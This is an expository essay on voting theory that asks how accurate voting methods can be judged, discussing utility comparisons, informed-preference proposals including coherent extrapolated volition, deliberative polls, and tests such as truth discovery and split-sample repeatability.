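Rescaling in this way treats the gap between best and worst as equally important to every voter. With two options, it always favours the majority's choice. The original totals instead treat a 6 as meaning the same from every voter. Dividing each voter's ratings by their sum gives every voter the same total to divide among the options, and B wins again, by about 72 to 28. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, describes this last rule as standard in research on distortion with utilities. Even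 under this rule, the lowest possible distortion of a voting method that doesn't use chance grows with the square of the number of options.

The version of distortion that uses distances needs no rescaling, because all the voters are on the same map. But it still relies on the assumption that a mile from the winner is equally bad for everyone, although a mile matters more to someone who can't drive. VSE simulations that turn distances into utilities have the same problem.

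These choices also affect which methods look accurate. In the German surveys, score voting with rescaled ratings elected the politician with the highest total 95.5% of the time. If the researchers had defined utility by the rescaled ratings, that method would have reached 100%, and ordinary score voting would have fallen below 100%.

### Can anyone compare utilities between people?

Arrow objected that satisfaction can't be compared between people, which would make a total across voters meaningless. A voter's choices may show that they prefer B to A, and perhaps even what risks they would take to get B. But as Shah points out, multiplying all of one voter's utilities by the same positive number leaves their ranking unchanged. Two voters could therefore cast the same ballot even if one's utilities were a hundred times larger than the other's.

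Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, replies that people who compare voting methods don't need to know real voters' utilities. They can assume a set of utilities, define the best candidate as the one with the highest total utility, and test every method on the same set. This keeps the comparison between different people's utilities fixed, so nobody can favour a method by changing it partway through. Green-Armytage and colleagues make a similar argument for simulations, though they admit they don't know how comparable the survey ratings are between people.

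This reply shows that the test can be consistent, but it can still favour one side. In the election between A and B, majority rule picks the wrong winner under the original ratings and the right one under the rescaled ratings. Testing every method on the original ratings wouldn't help someone who thinks the rescaled ones are correct.

A better reply is that rough comparisons are often enough. On the original ratings, A's supporters would gain 1 point each if A won, and B's would gain 10 points each if B won. B has the higher total unless a point matters at least 9.6 times as much to A's supporters as to B's. People often make rougher judgments than this, such as when they give up a bus seat to someone on crutches. If the ratings had been closer, the answer would have depended on comparing voters' satisfaction more precisely than anyone can. Total satisfaction is therefore most useful as a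 standard when one option is far better than another, and least useful in close elections, where methods are also more likely to disagree.

### Should a majority lose to a minority that cares more?

A majoritarian may accept that B gives voters more satisfaction than A and still say that A should win, because more people want A. This conflict arises in some close elections, according to Equal Vote's *Glossary for Voting Theory Enthusiasts*.

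Technically Exists illustrates the disagreement with three friends ordering a pizza with one topping. All three like mushrooms. Two slightly prefer pepperoni, but the third is a vegetarian. The majority wants pepperoni, but mushrooms give the highest total satisfaction. The post reports that in several surveys most people chose mushrooms.

Majoritarians can answer that friends sharing a meal know each other well enough to tell who really minds, and have little reason to lie about it. But in an election, any group can claim to care intensely, and if such claims earn extra influence, the people who exaggerate most will have the most power. The survey results give this worry some support. In more than 80% of the elections, some group of voters could have gained under score voting by misreporting its ratings. STAR itself would choose pepperoni if the friends scored the toppings honestly, because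 its final runoff gives each person one vote.

This is a strong argument against using score voting in a bitterly divided country. But it is about how to find the best option, and doesn't show that the majority's choice is best. Someone who wants the greatest total satisfaction could support majority rule because it is harder to manipulate. Other majoritarians support it because they think equal citizens should have equal power over the result, however strongly they feel. They think the 51 voters who slightly prefer A are entitled to win, and that electing B would be unjust even if everyone's ratings were honest. Better measurements of satisfaction can't settle their disagreement with people who want to maximize it.

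### Sum, product or minimum

Egalitarians object instead that totals ignore how satisfaction is divided among voters. The three voters' ratings of X, Y and Z show this. The table adds two other ways of combining those ratings.

| | Ratings | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| **Y** | 9, 7, 3 | 19 | 189 | 3 |
| **Z** | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

The sum picks X, which two voters rate very highly and the third rates very low. The minimum picks Z because it depends only on the lowest rating. The product picks Y because a very low rating reduces a product sharply, but a high rating from another voter can partly make up for it. VSE uses the sum, so Z scores −125%, even though no voter rates it below 5. Lehtinen says that once strength of preference counts, the only options seem to be the sum and the product, but an egalitarian would want to include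 the minimum too.

A defender of the sum can say that it already gives some protection to people who are badly off. If a new bus route would change the life of someone without a car and save a driver five minutes, the first person gains more utility, and that gain counts for more in the sum. Maximizing the minimum can also mean giving up large gains for almost everyone to spare one person a small loss. In a city of a million people, it would mean choosing an option that everyone rates 5 over one that a single resident rates 4 and everyone else rates 10. An egalitarian could instead maximize the product, which also gives extra weight to low ratings but would favor the second option here.

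All three formulas depend on the scale, but in different ways. Suppose the third voter is a harsh grader whose ratings should all be ten times higher. The sum then picks Z instead of X, and the minimum picks X instead of Z. The product still picks Y, because every option's product is multiplied by ten. But the product needs a meaningful zero. If all nine original ratings go up by 10, the sum still picks X and the minimum still picks Z, while the product switches from Y to X.

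A method that keeps average distance low also gives some protection to the voter furthest from the winner. Cai and colleagues cite a result that a method with distortion D for average distance has distortion of at most D + 2 for many other ways of combining distances, including taking the largest. If a method has a distortion of 3, the largest distance between any voter and the winner is therefore at most five times what it would be under the candidate who minimizes it. An egalitarian might reasonably find that limit too loose.

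## Could accuracy mean what voters would choose if better informed?

Any method of combining voters' ratings gives a result that depends on what voters believe about the candidates. Someone may give a candidate 10 out of 10 because of a promise the candidate never made. Under another proposal, a result is accurate when it matches voters' idealised preferences, meaning what they would want if they were better informed or had reflected more.

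Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, give the example of two policies, A and B, that are identical except that A is disastrous for the environment and B is good for it. Voters who care deeply about the environment choose A because they have mixed up the two. Once they realised their mistake, they would probably deny that they had ever wanted A. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen conclude that the will of the people is what a majority would prefer with full information, if there is such a majority.

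A voting method uses only the ballots, so it can't correct mistakes voters make because they lack information. If most voters choose A, majority rule will elect A, and so will any other reasonable method. Researchers have therefore mostly studied how much votes differ from informed preferences, not which method best matches them.

### Correct voting

The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk say people vote correctly if they choose the candidate they would have chosen with full information. *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, by Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, describes two ways to measure this. In one experiment, people voted in a mock presidential primary and then received complete information about two of the candidates. About two thirds said they would keep their original vote.

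Outside the laboratory, researchers use surveys to work out which candidate best fits a voter's own party loyalty, policy opinions and other views. To place the candidates on the issues, they average the answers of respondents who know more about politics than most. In the experiments, the two measures agreed for only three quarters of the voters, so the survey measure is a rough guide to what an individual would decide after reading everything.

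By the survey measure, an average of 75.1% of voters chose correctly in the nine US presidential elections from 1972 to 2004, ranging from under 51% in 1980 to just over 85% in 2004. People were more likely to vote correctly if they knew more about politics or if the candidates' policies were further apart, and less likely if there was a serious third candidate. *Correct Voting Across Thirty-Three Democracies* (2013) likewise found less correct voting in elections with more parties. This is a problem for voting reformers, because a method that encourages more candidates to stand may also lead more people to vote incorrectly. *ANES Correct Voting* (Lau, 2024) provides data that extend the American estimates to the 2020 election.

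In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tried something similar with an AI model. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, along with how much each issue mattered to each voter. They asked it which party each person should have voted for in 2025, then checked the advice against experts' ratings of the parties. Just over half of the voters would have got a closer match to their views by following the advice, about a third had already voted for the recommended party, and just over 12% would have got a worse match.

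So on these issues, more than half of the Germans did not vote for their best match, compared with about a quarter of the Americans. But the German test ignored everything else, including whether a voter trusted the party. The method used to find the best match also made a large difference. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, though only 15% had voted for it. A simple formula using the same three issues and the experts' ratings recommended it to about 19%.

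All these tests take voters' own opinions as given. Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, objects that those opinions may rest on mistakes. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, though it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Someone who voted against Reagan's party because of that belief could still count as voting correctly.

### Simulating an informed electorate

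Bartels tried to estimate how people would vote if better information could change their opinions too. Studies of this kind usually start with a short quiz about politics, such as who holds which office. The researchers fit a statistical model that predicts people's votes from their quiz scores and characteristics such as age, income and education. They then give everyone the top score in the model, leave everything else unchanged, and see how the predicted result differs from the real one. For example, if 60% of well-informed retired teachers vote for the left and only 50% of badly informed ones do, the researchers attribute the difference to information.

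Bartels (1996) applied a version of this method to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, an individual's chance of voting for a given candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better. Scott Althaus, who later wrote *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, applied the same idea to opinions about policy. On some issues, the public looked more progressive than it would have if fully informed, and on others more conservative.

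The table compares the average gap between real and simulated results in several studies, which measure the gap in slightly different ways. For most of the studies, the figures come from Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen's summary.

| Elections | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Six US presidential elections | 3 |
| Six Canadian elections | 2.3 |
| Six Swedish elections | 2.7 |
| European Parliament elections in three countries | 3.5 |
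| UK referendum on EU membership, 2016 | 9.7 to 10.6 |

Gaps of two or three points matter only when the result is close. According to *Why information matters in politics*, a guide to these models, better information would probably have changed the outcome of one of the Canadian elections and two of the Swedish ones.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen produced the referendum result themselves, using a 2017 survey of 2,067 people that included six questions about politics. In their simulation, support for leaving the EU fell from 51.9% to about 42%, turning a narrow Leave win into a clear Remain win.

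This doesn't show that 10% of the electorate would have changed sides after reading a good briefing. The quiz tested general political knowledge, not knowledge of what leaving the EU would involve. People who do well on such quizzes may also differ from otherwise similar people in ways the survey didn't record, such as how much they trust official institutions. If so, part of the gap comes from those differences rather than from knowledge.

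Following the same people over time gives better evidence that information itself matters. Fenger did this for the Brexit referendum and three EU referendums in Denmark. Voters who learned about a proposal's benefits during the campaign became more likely to support it than voters who didn't, and those who learned about its drawbacks became less likely to.

A small gap between actual and informed preferences can also be a bad sign. In *Do We Live in a “Post-Truth” Era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij found that information made less and less difference to Americans' views on several central issues between 2004 and 2016. Ahlstrom-Vij takes this as a sign that facts had less influence on what people wanted, though voters may instead have been learning more. An electorate that ignored facts completely would have no gap, so its decisions would be perfectly accurate by this criterion.

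### Deliberative polls

One can also inform some real voters instead of simulating informed ones. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing deliberative polling in the late 1980s and held the first such poll in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The organisers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. The participants then answer the same survey again.

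In 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas for the Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. Some opinions changed a lot. For example, the share of Republican participants who wanted to require undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79% before the event to 40% afterwards. Fishkin and colleagues reported in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) that the participants still voted differently from the control group a year later.

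In a more recent poll, 175 Pennsylvanians met in Philadelphia in June 2025 and answered 65 questions before and after the meeting (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* reported that opinions shifted on subjects from immigration to health care. But a random sample of 175 people has a margin of error of about seven points, so the poll couldn't show whom fully informed Pennsylvanians would elect in a close race.

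Deliberative polls have the advantage that real people do the reflecting. But the organisers choose the briefing material and the experts, and confident neighbours, as well as good arguments, may sway participants. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, ask whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom or shifts everyone's views in the same way. If everyone's views shift in the same way, the evidence may have been strong, but we would expect the same result from slanted material.

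### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took the idea much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a machine far more intelligent than people. The machine should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, then act on those wishes where they agree.

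This requires much more than correcting factual mistakes. For each person, the machine would have to predict which new facts would change their mind, what they would conclude after thinking for much longer, and how their character would develop if they became more like the person they hoped to be. It would also have to predict how billions of people would influence each other as they changed. Yudkowsky wanted people's wishes to determine how the machine extrapolates those wishes, so it would also have to work out what each person thinks about being idealised.

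Yudkowsky expected some of these predictions to fail and named three ways they could. "Spread" means that a person's extrapolated wishes could turn out in many different ways, "muddle" means that they contradict each other, and "distance" means that they would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. The machine should be more cautious as any of these increases.

The essay says much less about what to do when different people's extrapolated wishes conflict. It rules out a simple majority vote, because a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. It also says blocking an action should take less agreement than bringing it about. But it gives no formula for weighing the strength of a preference against the number of people who hold it, and no way to compare the strength of two people's wishes.

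Doing nothing when people disagree is reasonable if the alternative is to rebuild the world, but it is less helpful in an election. If voters' extrapolated wishes don't agree on a mayor, doing nothing means leaving the office empty or keeping the old mayor, and most voters may dislike both options.

### Which facts, and in what order?

Suppose Ana has to vote on a dam. She first meets families whose village the dam would flood, and comes to care about them so much that the engineers' figures on flood control hardly move her. If she had first met people downstream who had lost children in a flood, she might have supported the dam and seen the loss of the village as sad but necessary. She would know the same facts in both cases but want different things.

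Under the standard rules of probability, the same evidence leads an ideal reasoner to the same beliefs in any order. But those rules don't determine how much Ana should care about the village. One could count only the preferences she would reach in every order, but then she may have no idealised preference about the dam. Averaging over all possible orders would produce an answer, but Ana might not reach that answer in any order.

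Someone also has to decide how much information is enough. In the referendum study, being fully informed meant answering all six quiz questions correctly, which 26% of the sample did. *Why information matters in politics* used a four-question quiz, and about 46% got everything right. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* reports that the political scientist Jane Mansbridge set a much higher standard, under which people's information should include what they would know if they had already lived through the consequences of each choice. No quiz comes close to this standard, and for most elections nobody knows what those consequences would be.

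More information doesn't always settle people's views, either. Panish (2025) found in *Informed or Overwhelmed?* that among people with low cognitive ability, those who consumed more political information had less stable opinions, mainly on technical issues. It is unclear which of these voters' informed opinions should count.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen reply to the worry that estimating informed preferences is elitist. Privileged people tend to know more about politics, so they are more likely to vote for what they really want. Taking everyone's vote at face value therefore favours them, and estimating informed preferences could help correct the bias. This is a fair point about who loses from ignorance, but the models use the minority of poor voters who do well on the quiz to estimate what other poor voters would want if they were informed, and that minority may not be typical.

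### Would the voter accept the idealised self's choice?

Suppose a devout man votes to keep a religious school open, but would lose his faith and vote to close it if he read enough history and philosophy. He may reasonably say that the man he would become is a different person, whose opinion is no more his own than a stranger's.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggested asking what the idealised self would want its actual, less informed self to want, rather than what it would want for itself. The man's idealised self might then vote to keep the school, because it knows how much the school matters to him. But it might also pity him for his faith and want him to lose it. Its advice represents him only if it still cares about what he cares about, and more information doesn't guarantee that.

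A modest version of the proposal largely avoids this problem. The voters who confused policies A and B needed only one fact, and they would immediately recognise the corrected choice as their own. The further idealisation goes beyond such corrections, the more likely it is to replace voters' values instead of helping voters act on them.

### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what makes informed preferences better than actual ones. People should read a thermometer in good light because it helps them get the temperature right. Someone who believes in independent truths about what is good can likewise say that informed people are better at finding them. But many people turn to informed preferences because they doubt that such truths exist. Without such truths, it is unclear why informed preferences should count for more. Constructivists, who rely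 on hypothetical agreement, face the same question.

One reply is that people already idealise. They look things up before voting, and afterwards they say they would have voted differently if they had known more. Enoch answers that they do this because they think there is something to get right, so someone who thinks there isn't can't use the practice to justify idealising.

The philosopher David Sobel gave a better reply in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). On this view, what matters is how people feel about the options as they really are. The voters who chose A were responding to the idea of a policy that was good for the environment, which A wasn't. Giving them the facts connects their preferences to the right option. This requires truths about what policies do, but no independent truth about which policy is best.

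Sobel's reply works well for factual mistakes. It gives less support to imagining voters as faster thinkers or better people, since those changes can alter what people want even from options they already understand. A defender of coherent extrapolated volition could say that people wish to be guided by the people they hope to become, and many probably do. But the idealised self then gets its authority from that actual wish, and has none over a voter who doesn't share it.

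### Informed voters can still disagree

Even if these problems had solutions, idealising each voter would not say how to combine their preferences. Suppose nine people are choosing between a swimming pool, a library and a park. At first they all rank the pool first, because they think the government will pay for it. Every method discussed so far that uses rankings would choose the pool. Then they learn that their own taxes would have to cover the cost. After as much reflection as anyone could ask for, their preferences are these:

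| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pool | Library | Park |
| 3 | Park | Library | Pool |
| 2 | Library | Park | Pool |

Plurality still chooses the pool, with four first choices. Instant runoff eliminates the library and transfers its two ballots to the park, which then beats the pool 5 to 4. But the library is the Condorcet winner, beating the pool 5 to 4 and the park 6 to 3. It also wins the Borda count, with 11 points to 8 for each of the others. If strength of feeling counts, any of the three could have the highest total utility.

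The methods all agreed on the pool before the voters knew the facts, but they disagree now that the voters know all of them. More information therefore won't resolve the disagreement.

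## Can a method be tested when nobody can check the winner?

Testing a voting method requires cases where somebody can tell whether it chose well. If it usually did, people could trust it in cases where nobody can check the result, including those where even fully informed voters leave the winner in dispute.

Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, compares this problem with one that chemists faced. To trust a thermometer, they had to know that it showed the right temperature, but they needed a thermometer they already trusted to know what that temperature was. Checking it against a better thermometer only raises the same question about the better one.

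Williams finds the same circle when people judge elections by a standard such as justice. They can conclude from an election that a policy is just only if they know the election was reliable, and to know that, they must already know whether the policy is just. They might escape the circle by trusting the procedure, trusting some of the outcomes, or repeatedly using each to correct the other.

### Trusting the procedure

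Chemists could define temperature as whatever a particular thermometer shows. Williams rejects this because that thermometer could then never be wrong, whereas chemists have repeatedly discovered better thermometers. The political equivalent is to define the right decision as whatever the voters choose, which would make a mistaken vote impossible.

Estlund takes a less drastic approach, looking for features of a procedure that would help it find the right answer, whatever that answer is. The jury theorem is an argument of this kind, but it assumes that voters are competent, independent and sincere, as Goodin and Spiekermann acknowledge about their own results. Williams quotes Estlund conceding in 1993 that without independent access to the truth, it seems impossible to establish publicly that voters do better than chance.

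This matters even if we only want to know which of two methods is more accurate. If 10,001 independent voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is almost always right, while a ballot drawn at random is right only 51% of the time. But if each voter is right 49% of the time, the random ballot is the more accurate method, because it is right 49% of the time and the majority is almost always wrong. Which method is better therefore depends on a two-point difference in voters' accuracy, which nobody could measure without knowing the right answers.

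Williams worries especially about what the paper calls Trojan horses, ideas of justice that sound public-spirited but serve someone's private interests. Goodin and Spiekermann suggest that campaign lies, such as the Leave campaign's exaggerated claims about the cost of EU membership, may have led British voters to the wrong decision in the 2016 referendum. Williams agrees that the result is less trustworthy if many people believed such claims. But the lies may have changed too few votes to matter, or even pushed people who were mistaken for other reasons towards the right decision.

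A defender of Estlund's approach can answer that some faults are obvious without knowing the right result. If a printer swaps two candidates' names on half the ballots, the election is clearly less reliable. Fixing such faults makes any method better. But most disagreements between voting methods are about other things, such as whether to count second choices and how much. The answer depends on how voters make mistakes, and the same 55 ballots pointed to A, D or E under different assumptions about that.

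### Trusting some outcomes

Chemists could also start from a temperature they already know, such as the boiling point of water, and trust any thermometer that measures it correctly. Estlund proposes a similar test for politics, based on "primary bads", which are disasters that everyone has reason to avoid: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. Estlund thinks that if democracies are good at avoiding these, we have some reason to trust them on questions where people disagree about the right answer.

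Williams objects that people also disagree about which disasters count. Some would add deaths from suicide and overdose, while others would leave out epidemics. Some would count the Iraq War of 2003, and others only wars on the scale of the world wars. Williams argues that scoring democracies on both a short list and a long one doesn't help, because someone will always want an even shorter or longer list.

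This objection seems too strong, because disagreement about the list matters only if it changes the result. Hannon (2024), in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, points out that democracies do better than other systems on many measures. For instance, they tend to prevent famines and don't generally murder their own citizens in large numbers. Almost any reasonable list would therefore favour democracy over dictatorship.

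Williams has another objection that is harder to answer. A thermometer containing impure mercury can be right at the boiling point and wrong everywhere else. Similarly, voters may take great care to avoid a famine and very little over a planning law, so their success in avoiding disasters may not carry over to ordinary decisions.

Disasters are also too blunt a test for comparing voting methods. Britain elects its members of parliament by plurality and France uses two rounds, but neither has had a famine in the past fifty years. Even if one had, the two countries differ in so many other ways that it would be hard to tell whether the voting method was to blame.

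Economic growth allows a finer test, because nearly everyone wants it and statisticians can measure it. In *Testing Epistemic Democracy's Claims for Majority Rule*, Berger and Sales compared what American voters believed about the economy with the change in average income after tax. Beliefs about the past year mostly followed income, with a correlation of 0.67, and voters who thought the economy had improved were more likely to support the president's party. Berger and Sales estimate that between three and eight popular votes for president since 1980 might have gone differently if voters' beliefs had not followed the facts.

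Williams replies that the candidate who is better for growth may not be the better candidate. That is true, but Berger and Sales claim only that being better on an issue voters agree about improves a candidate's chances. A more serious problem is that their evidence shows only that voters noticed how the economy had done under the party in office. It doesn't show that the winners delivered more growth than the losers would have, which nobody can observe.

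A more modest test, which Hannon takes from the political theorist Felix Gerlsbeck, is whether a decision improved a situation that everyone agreed was bad. If growth is too slow, people may be able to see that a tax cut helped, even if they can't tell whether public spending would have helped more. This test could show that a procedure is better than doing nothing, but not which of two methods is better when one would have chosen the tax cut and the other the spending.

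One could also test procedures on questions outside politics. Hannon cites a logic puzzle that about 15% of people solve alone and up to 80% solve after discussing it in a group. This is good evidence that discussion helps with puzzles whose solution people recognise once someone explains it, but it is much less certain that discussion helps as much with abortion or taxes.

Questions with answers that people can check are the easiest to use for testing a voting method, but they may also be unusual because often nobody needs to settle them by voting. Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, imagines a town that is deciding whether to build a bridge. The decision depends entirely on whether the bridge would be stable, and the town engineer can work that out, so the town would be foolish to vote on it.

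### Correcting both together

Chemists eventually solved their circular problem by building imperfect instruments that helped them correct the beliefs they had used to build them. They did this without finding a perfect thermometer or a temperature they could be sure of. Williams draws on a history of temperature by the philosopher Hasok Chang. People started with their own sense of hot and cold. They noticed that fluids expand when they feel hotter, and used this to build instruments more sensitive than touch. Later they used the boiling point of water to mark a numerical scale. They then found that the boiling point was less steady than they had thought, and switched to the temperature of steam.

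Williams thinks people who evaluate elections should work in a similar way. Suppose researchers judge that an election was reliable, but that the winner later started a disastrous war. They could reconsider whether the war was a disaster or whether the election was reliable, and keep revising both judgments until they fit together.

Goodin and Estlund developed a version of this that starts from the pattern of votes. If 98% of people vote the same way, the jury theorem implies that the average voter is right either 98% of the time or 2% of the time. Neither is believable, so many voters probably copied each other. If most white voters choose one side and most black voters the other, people are probably voting for their own group's interests. When neither warning sign appears, Goodin and Estlund presume that the voters are competent and that the majority is probably right.

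Williams finds this too imprecise. Every important election involves some copying and some self-interest, and the pattern of votes doesn't show whether there was enough of either to change the result. Williams also sees no reason to presume that ordinary people are competent at politics, when nobody would presume that they are competent at mechanical engineering. Evaluating an election can also affect later ones, whereas distrusting a thermometer doesn't change the temperature of the water. If experts announce that elections work badly, conscientious voters may stop making an effort, which would make elections work worse.

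Correcting both together is still the most promising of the three approaches, because it doesn't have to start from anything certain. But judgments can fit together and all be wrong. A Swiss man in 1959 could have believed that women had no right to vote and that elections without them worked well, and each belief would have supported the other. Chemists can guard against this by checking whether thermometers made from different materials agree, but two independent sources of opinion about justice are harder to find in the same country.

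### Inferring competence from agreement

People's agreements can reveal much more about their competence when they answer many questions instead of one. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara answer a long list of yes-or-no questions whose right answers nobody knows. Ann and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ann and Cara on 66%, and Ben and Cara on 62%. Assume that their errors are independent and that each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no.

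Two people agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong, which gives one equation for each pair. Exactly two solutions fit all three equations. Either Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cara 70%, or Ann is right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cara 30%.

In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) proves a more general result that allows people to be better at recognising one kind of answer than the other. Three people with independent errors are again enough to narrow the possibilities to two, but their agreements alone don't determine which of the two is correct. Corrada-Emmanuel picks the solution in which people are more accurate overall. That choice still relies on an assumption about people's accuracy, though a weaker one than Condorcet's.

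For rankings, Meir, Amir and colleagues, in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation*, estimate people's competence from how close they are to everyone else. The idea is that good judges resemble each other because they are all close to the truth, while bad judges are wrong in different ways. Suppose a voter orders a fraction f of the pairs wrongly, the average voter orders a fraction µ wrongly, and all their errors are independent. The expected share of pairs on which this voter disagrees with another is then

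µ + (1 − 2µ) × f

If the average voter gets 30% of the pairs wrong, someone who gets 10% wrong disagrees with others on 34% of pairs, and someone who gets 50% wrong disagrees on 50%. A voting method can therefore be made more accurate by giving extra weight to voters who disagree less with the others. *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* (2019), a fuller version of the same work, reports that this simple approach outperformed more elaborate ones on real and simulated data.

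If the average voter gets more than half of the pairs wrong, however, the relationship reverses, and the extra weight would go to the worst judges. If the average is 60% wrong, someone who gets 10% wrong disagrees with others on 58% of pairs, while someone who gets 80% wrong disagrees on only 44%.

When judges are rated by how closely they agree with the crowd, shared errors can make a good judge look no better than a bad one. In an example from Meir and colleagues, the true ranking is ABC but nearly everyone answers ACB. Someone who answers BAC has one pair wrong, and someone who answers CBA has all three wrong. Both disagree with the crowd on two pairs, so they look equally competent.

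The approach makes no sense if people want different things. On the 55 ballots, the 18 voters who rank A first disagree with the average other voter on 5.0 of the ten pairs, while the nine who rank the options DCEBA disagree on 3.9. If the options are places for a party, giving those 18 less weight would penalise them for living in a different part of town.

Another technique can find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it, and the winner is the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 60% of people say yes and expect 90% to agree with them. The other 40% know the answer is no, but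 they also know that many people think otherwise, so they predict that 60% will say yes. The average prediction is 78% yes. Since only 60% say yes, "no" is surprisingly popular and wins.

The difference can be much smaller. In another of their examples, 40% of people choose the right ranking of two options, and people predict on average that 34.1% will. The right ranking wins with a minority of the votes because its share is higher than predicted. Hosseini and colleagues also tested the idea on 720 people, who answered questions about geography, films and art. Using predictions as well as votes recovered the true rankings better than conventional voting methods did.

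The technique assumes that one answer is right, that people report their opinions honestly, and that they have a good idea of how common each opinion would be if each answer were true. Suppose 60% of a film jury prefer the tragedy to the comedy, but on average the jurors expected 78% to prefer it. The comedy is surprisingly popular, but this shows only that the jurors misjudged each other's taste.

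### Splitting the voters in two

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proposes a test that doesn't assume a right answer. It measures repeatability, which is how far a method gives the same result when applied to another sample of similar voters. The idea comes partly from experiments in peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two separate panels assess the same papers, and the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers. Many people saw this as a sign that the decisions were arbitrary.

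An election normally happens only once, so the researchers create two samples by splitting the voters. Their procedure, Aggregation by Consistency, works as follows:

1. Choose a list of permitted methods.
2. Assign each voter to one of two groups by flipping a coin.
3. Apply every method to each group separately, and measure how much its two results differ.
4. Repeat this for many random splits, and use the method with the smallest average difference.

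To compare two rankings, the researchers count the pairs of options that appear in opposite orders. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts as half. Without this penalty for ties, a method that always ranked all options equal would look perfectly consistent.

Their worked example compares plurality with veto, a method that ranks options by how few voters put them last. A third of the voters rank the options ABC, a third ACB and a third BCA, with at least two voters in each group.

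Under veto, all three options have the same number of last places. If A has more last places than B in one group, it must have fewer in the other. The two results then put A and B in opposite orders, which counts as a disagreement of 1. Otherwise, A and B tie in both groups, which counts as ½. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the expected disagreement is at least 3 × ½ = 1.5.

Nobody puts C first, so under plurality both groups rank A above C unless all of A's supporters land in the same group. A has at least four supporters, so the chance of this is at most 1/8, and the resulting tie between A and C adds at most 1/16 to the expected disagreement. B has at least two supporters, so the chance that they all land in the same group is at most 1/2, and the resulting tie between B and C adds at most 1/4. Even if the groups always disagree about A and B, the total is at most 1 + 1/16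 + 1/4 = 1.3125.

Aggregation by Consistency therefore picks plurality. This seems sensible, because the first places clearly favour A while the last places provide no information. The bounds also understate the difference. With six voters, the expected disagreement is about 0.77 for plurality and 2.44 for veto.

### Tests on simulated and real rankings

The procedure doesn't assume a right answer, but the researchers also tested it in simulations with a true ranking. In these, 100 voters each ranked ten of 100 items, with independent errors. When the errors followed Condorcet's pairwise model, Kemeny's method came closest to the true ranking and also had the lowest disagreement between groups. Under a different noise model, the maximum likelihood method for that model did best on both measures. Aggregation by Consistency would therefore have picked the most accurate of the methods tested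 in each case, without any information about the noise model.

The researchers then took 119 proposals for telescope time, each with six to eight review scores. They randomly split each proposal's scores in half and ranked all the proposals once using each half. On their scale, 0 means the two rankings are identical and 1 means they are exact opposites, so unrelated rankings would average 0.5.

| How the scores are combined | Average disagreement |
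|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.364 |
| Geometric mean | 0.369 |
| Median | 0.371 |
| Highest score | 0.409 |
| Lowest score | 0.444 |

The mean score is more repeatable than the highest score, as expected, since a single enthusiastic reviewer determines the highest score. But some people want peer review to favour proposals that have one such champion, and they may accept less repeatability in exchange. Even the mean is not very repeatable, since its two rankings disagree on more than a third of the pairs.

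Reviewers for another telescope had ranked proposals instead of scoring them. Astronomers had considered discarding each proposal's best and worst positions before applying the Borda count, so that one eccentric reviewer would matter less. But this made the results less repeatable. The groups disagreed more, probably because each proposal had only ten reviewers, about five in each half of the split.

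The researchers also tested the methods on 25 American city elections, held from 2008 to 2012, with between 2,477 and 262,312 voters. In 21 of them, at least one method had no disagreement between the groups in any of the splits tested. This is unsurprising, because two random halves of such a large electorate are very similar. It is more interesting that this method varied between elections, and that no single method was the most repeatable in all 25. All the elections had used instant runoff, and in some of them it was the least repeatable method.

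### Repeatable but wrong

A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is perfectly repeatable. In statistics, the average squared error of an estimate is the sum of two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average estimate is from the truth, and variance is how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. Comparing estimates from two samples can reveal the variance, which is half their average squared difference, but not the bias, which is the same in both.

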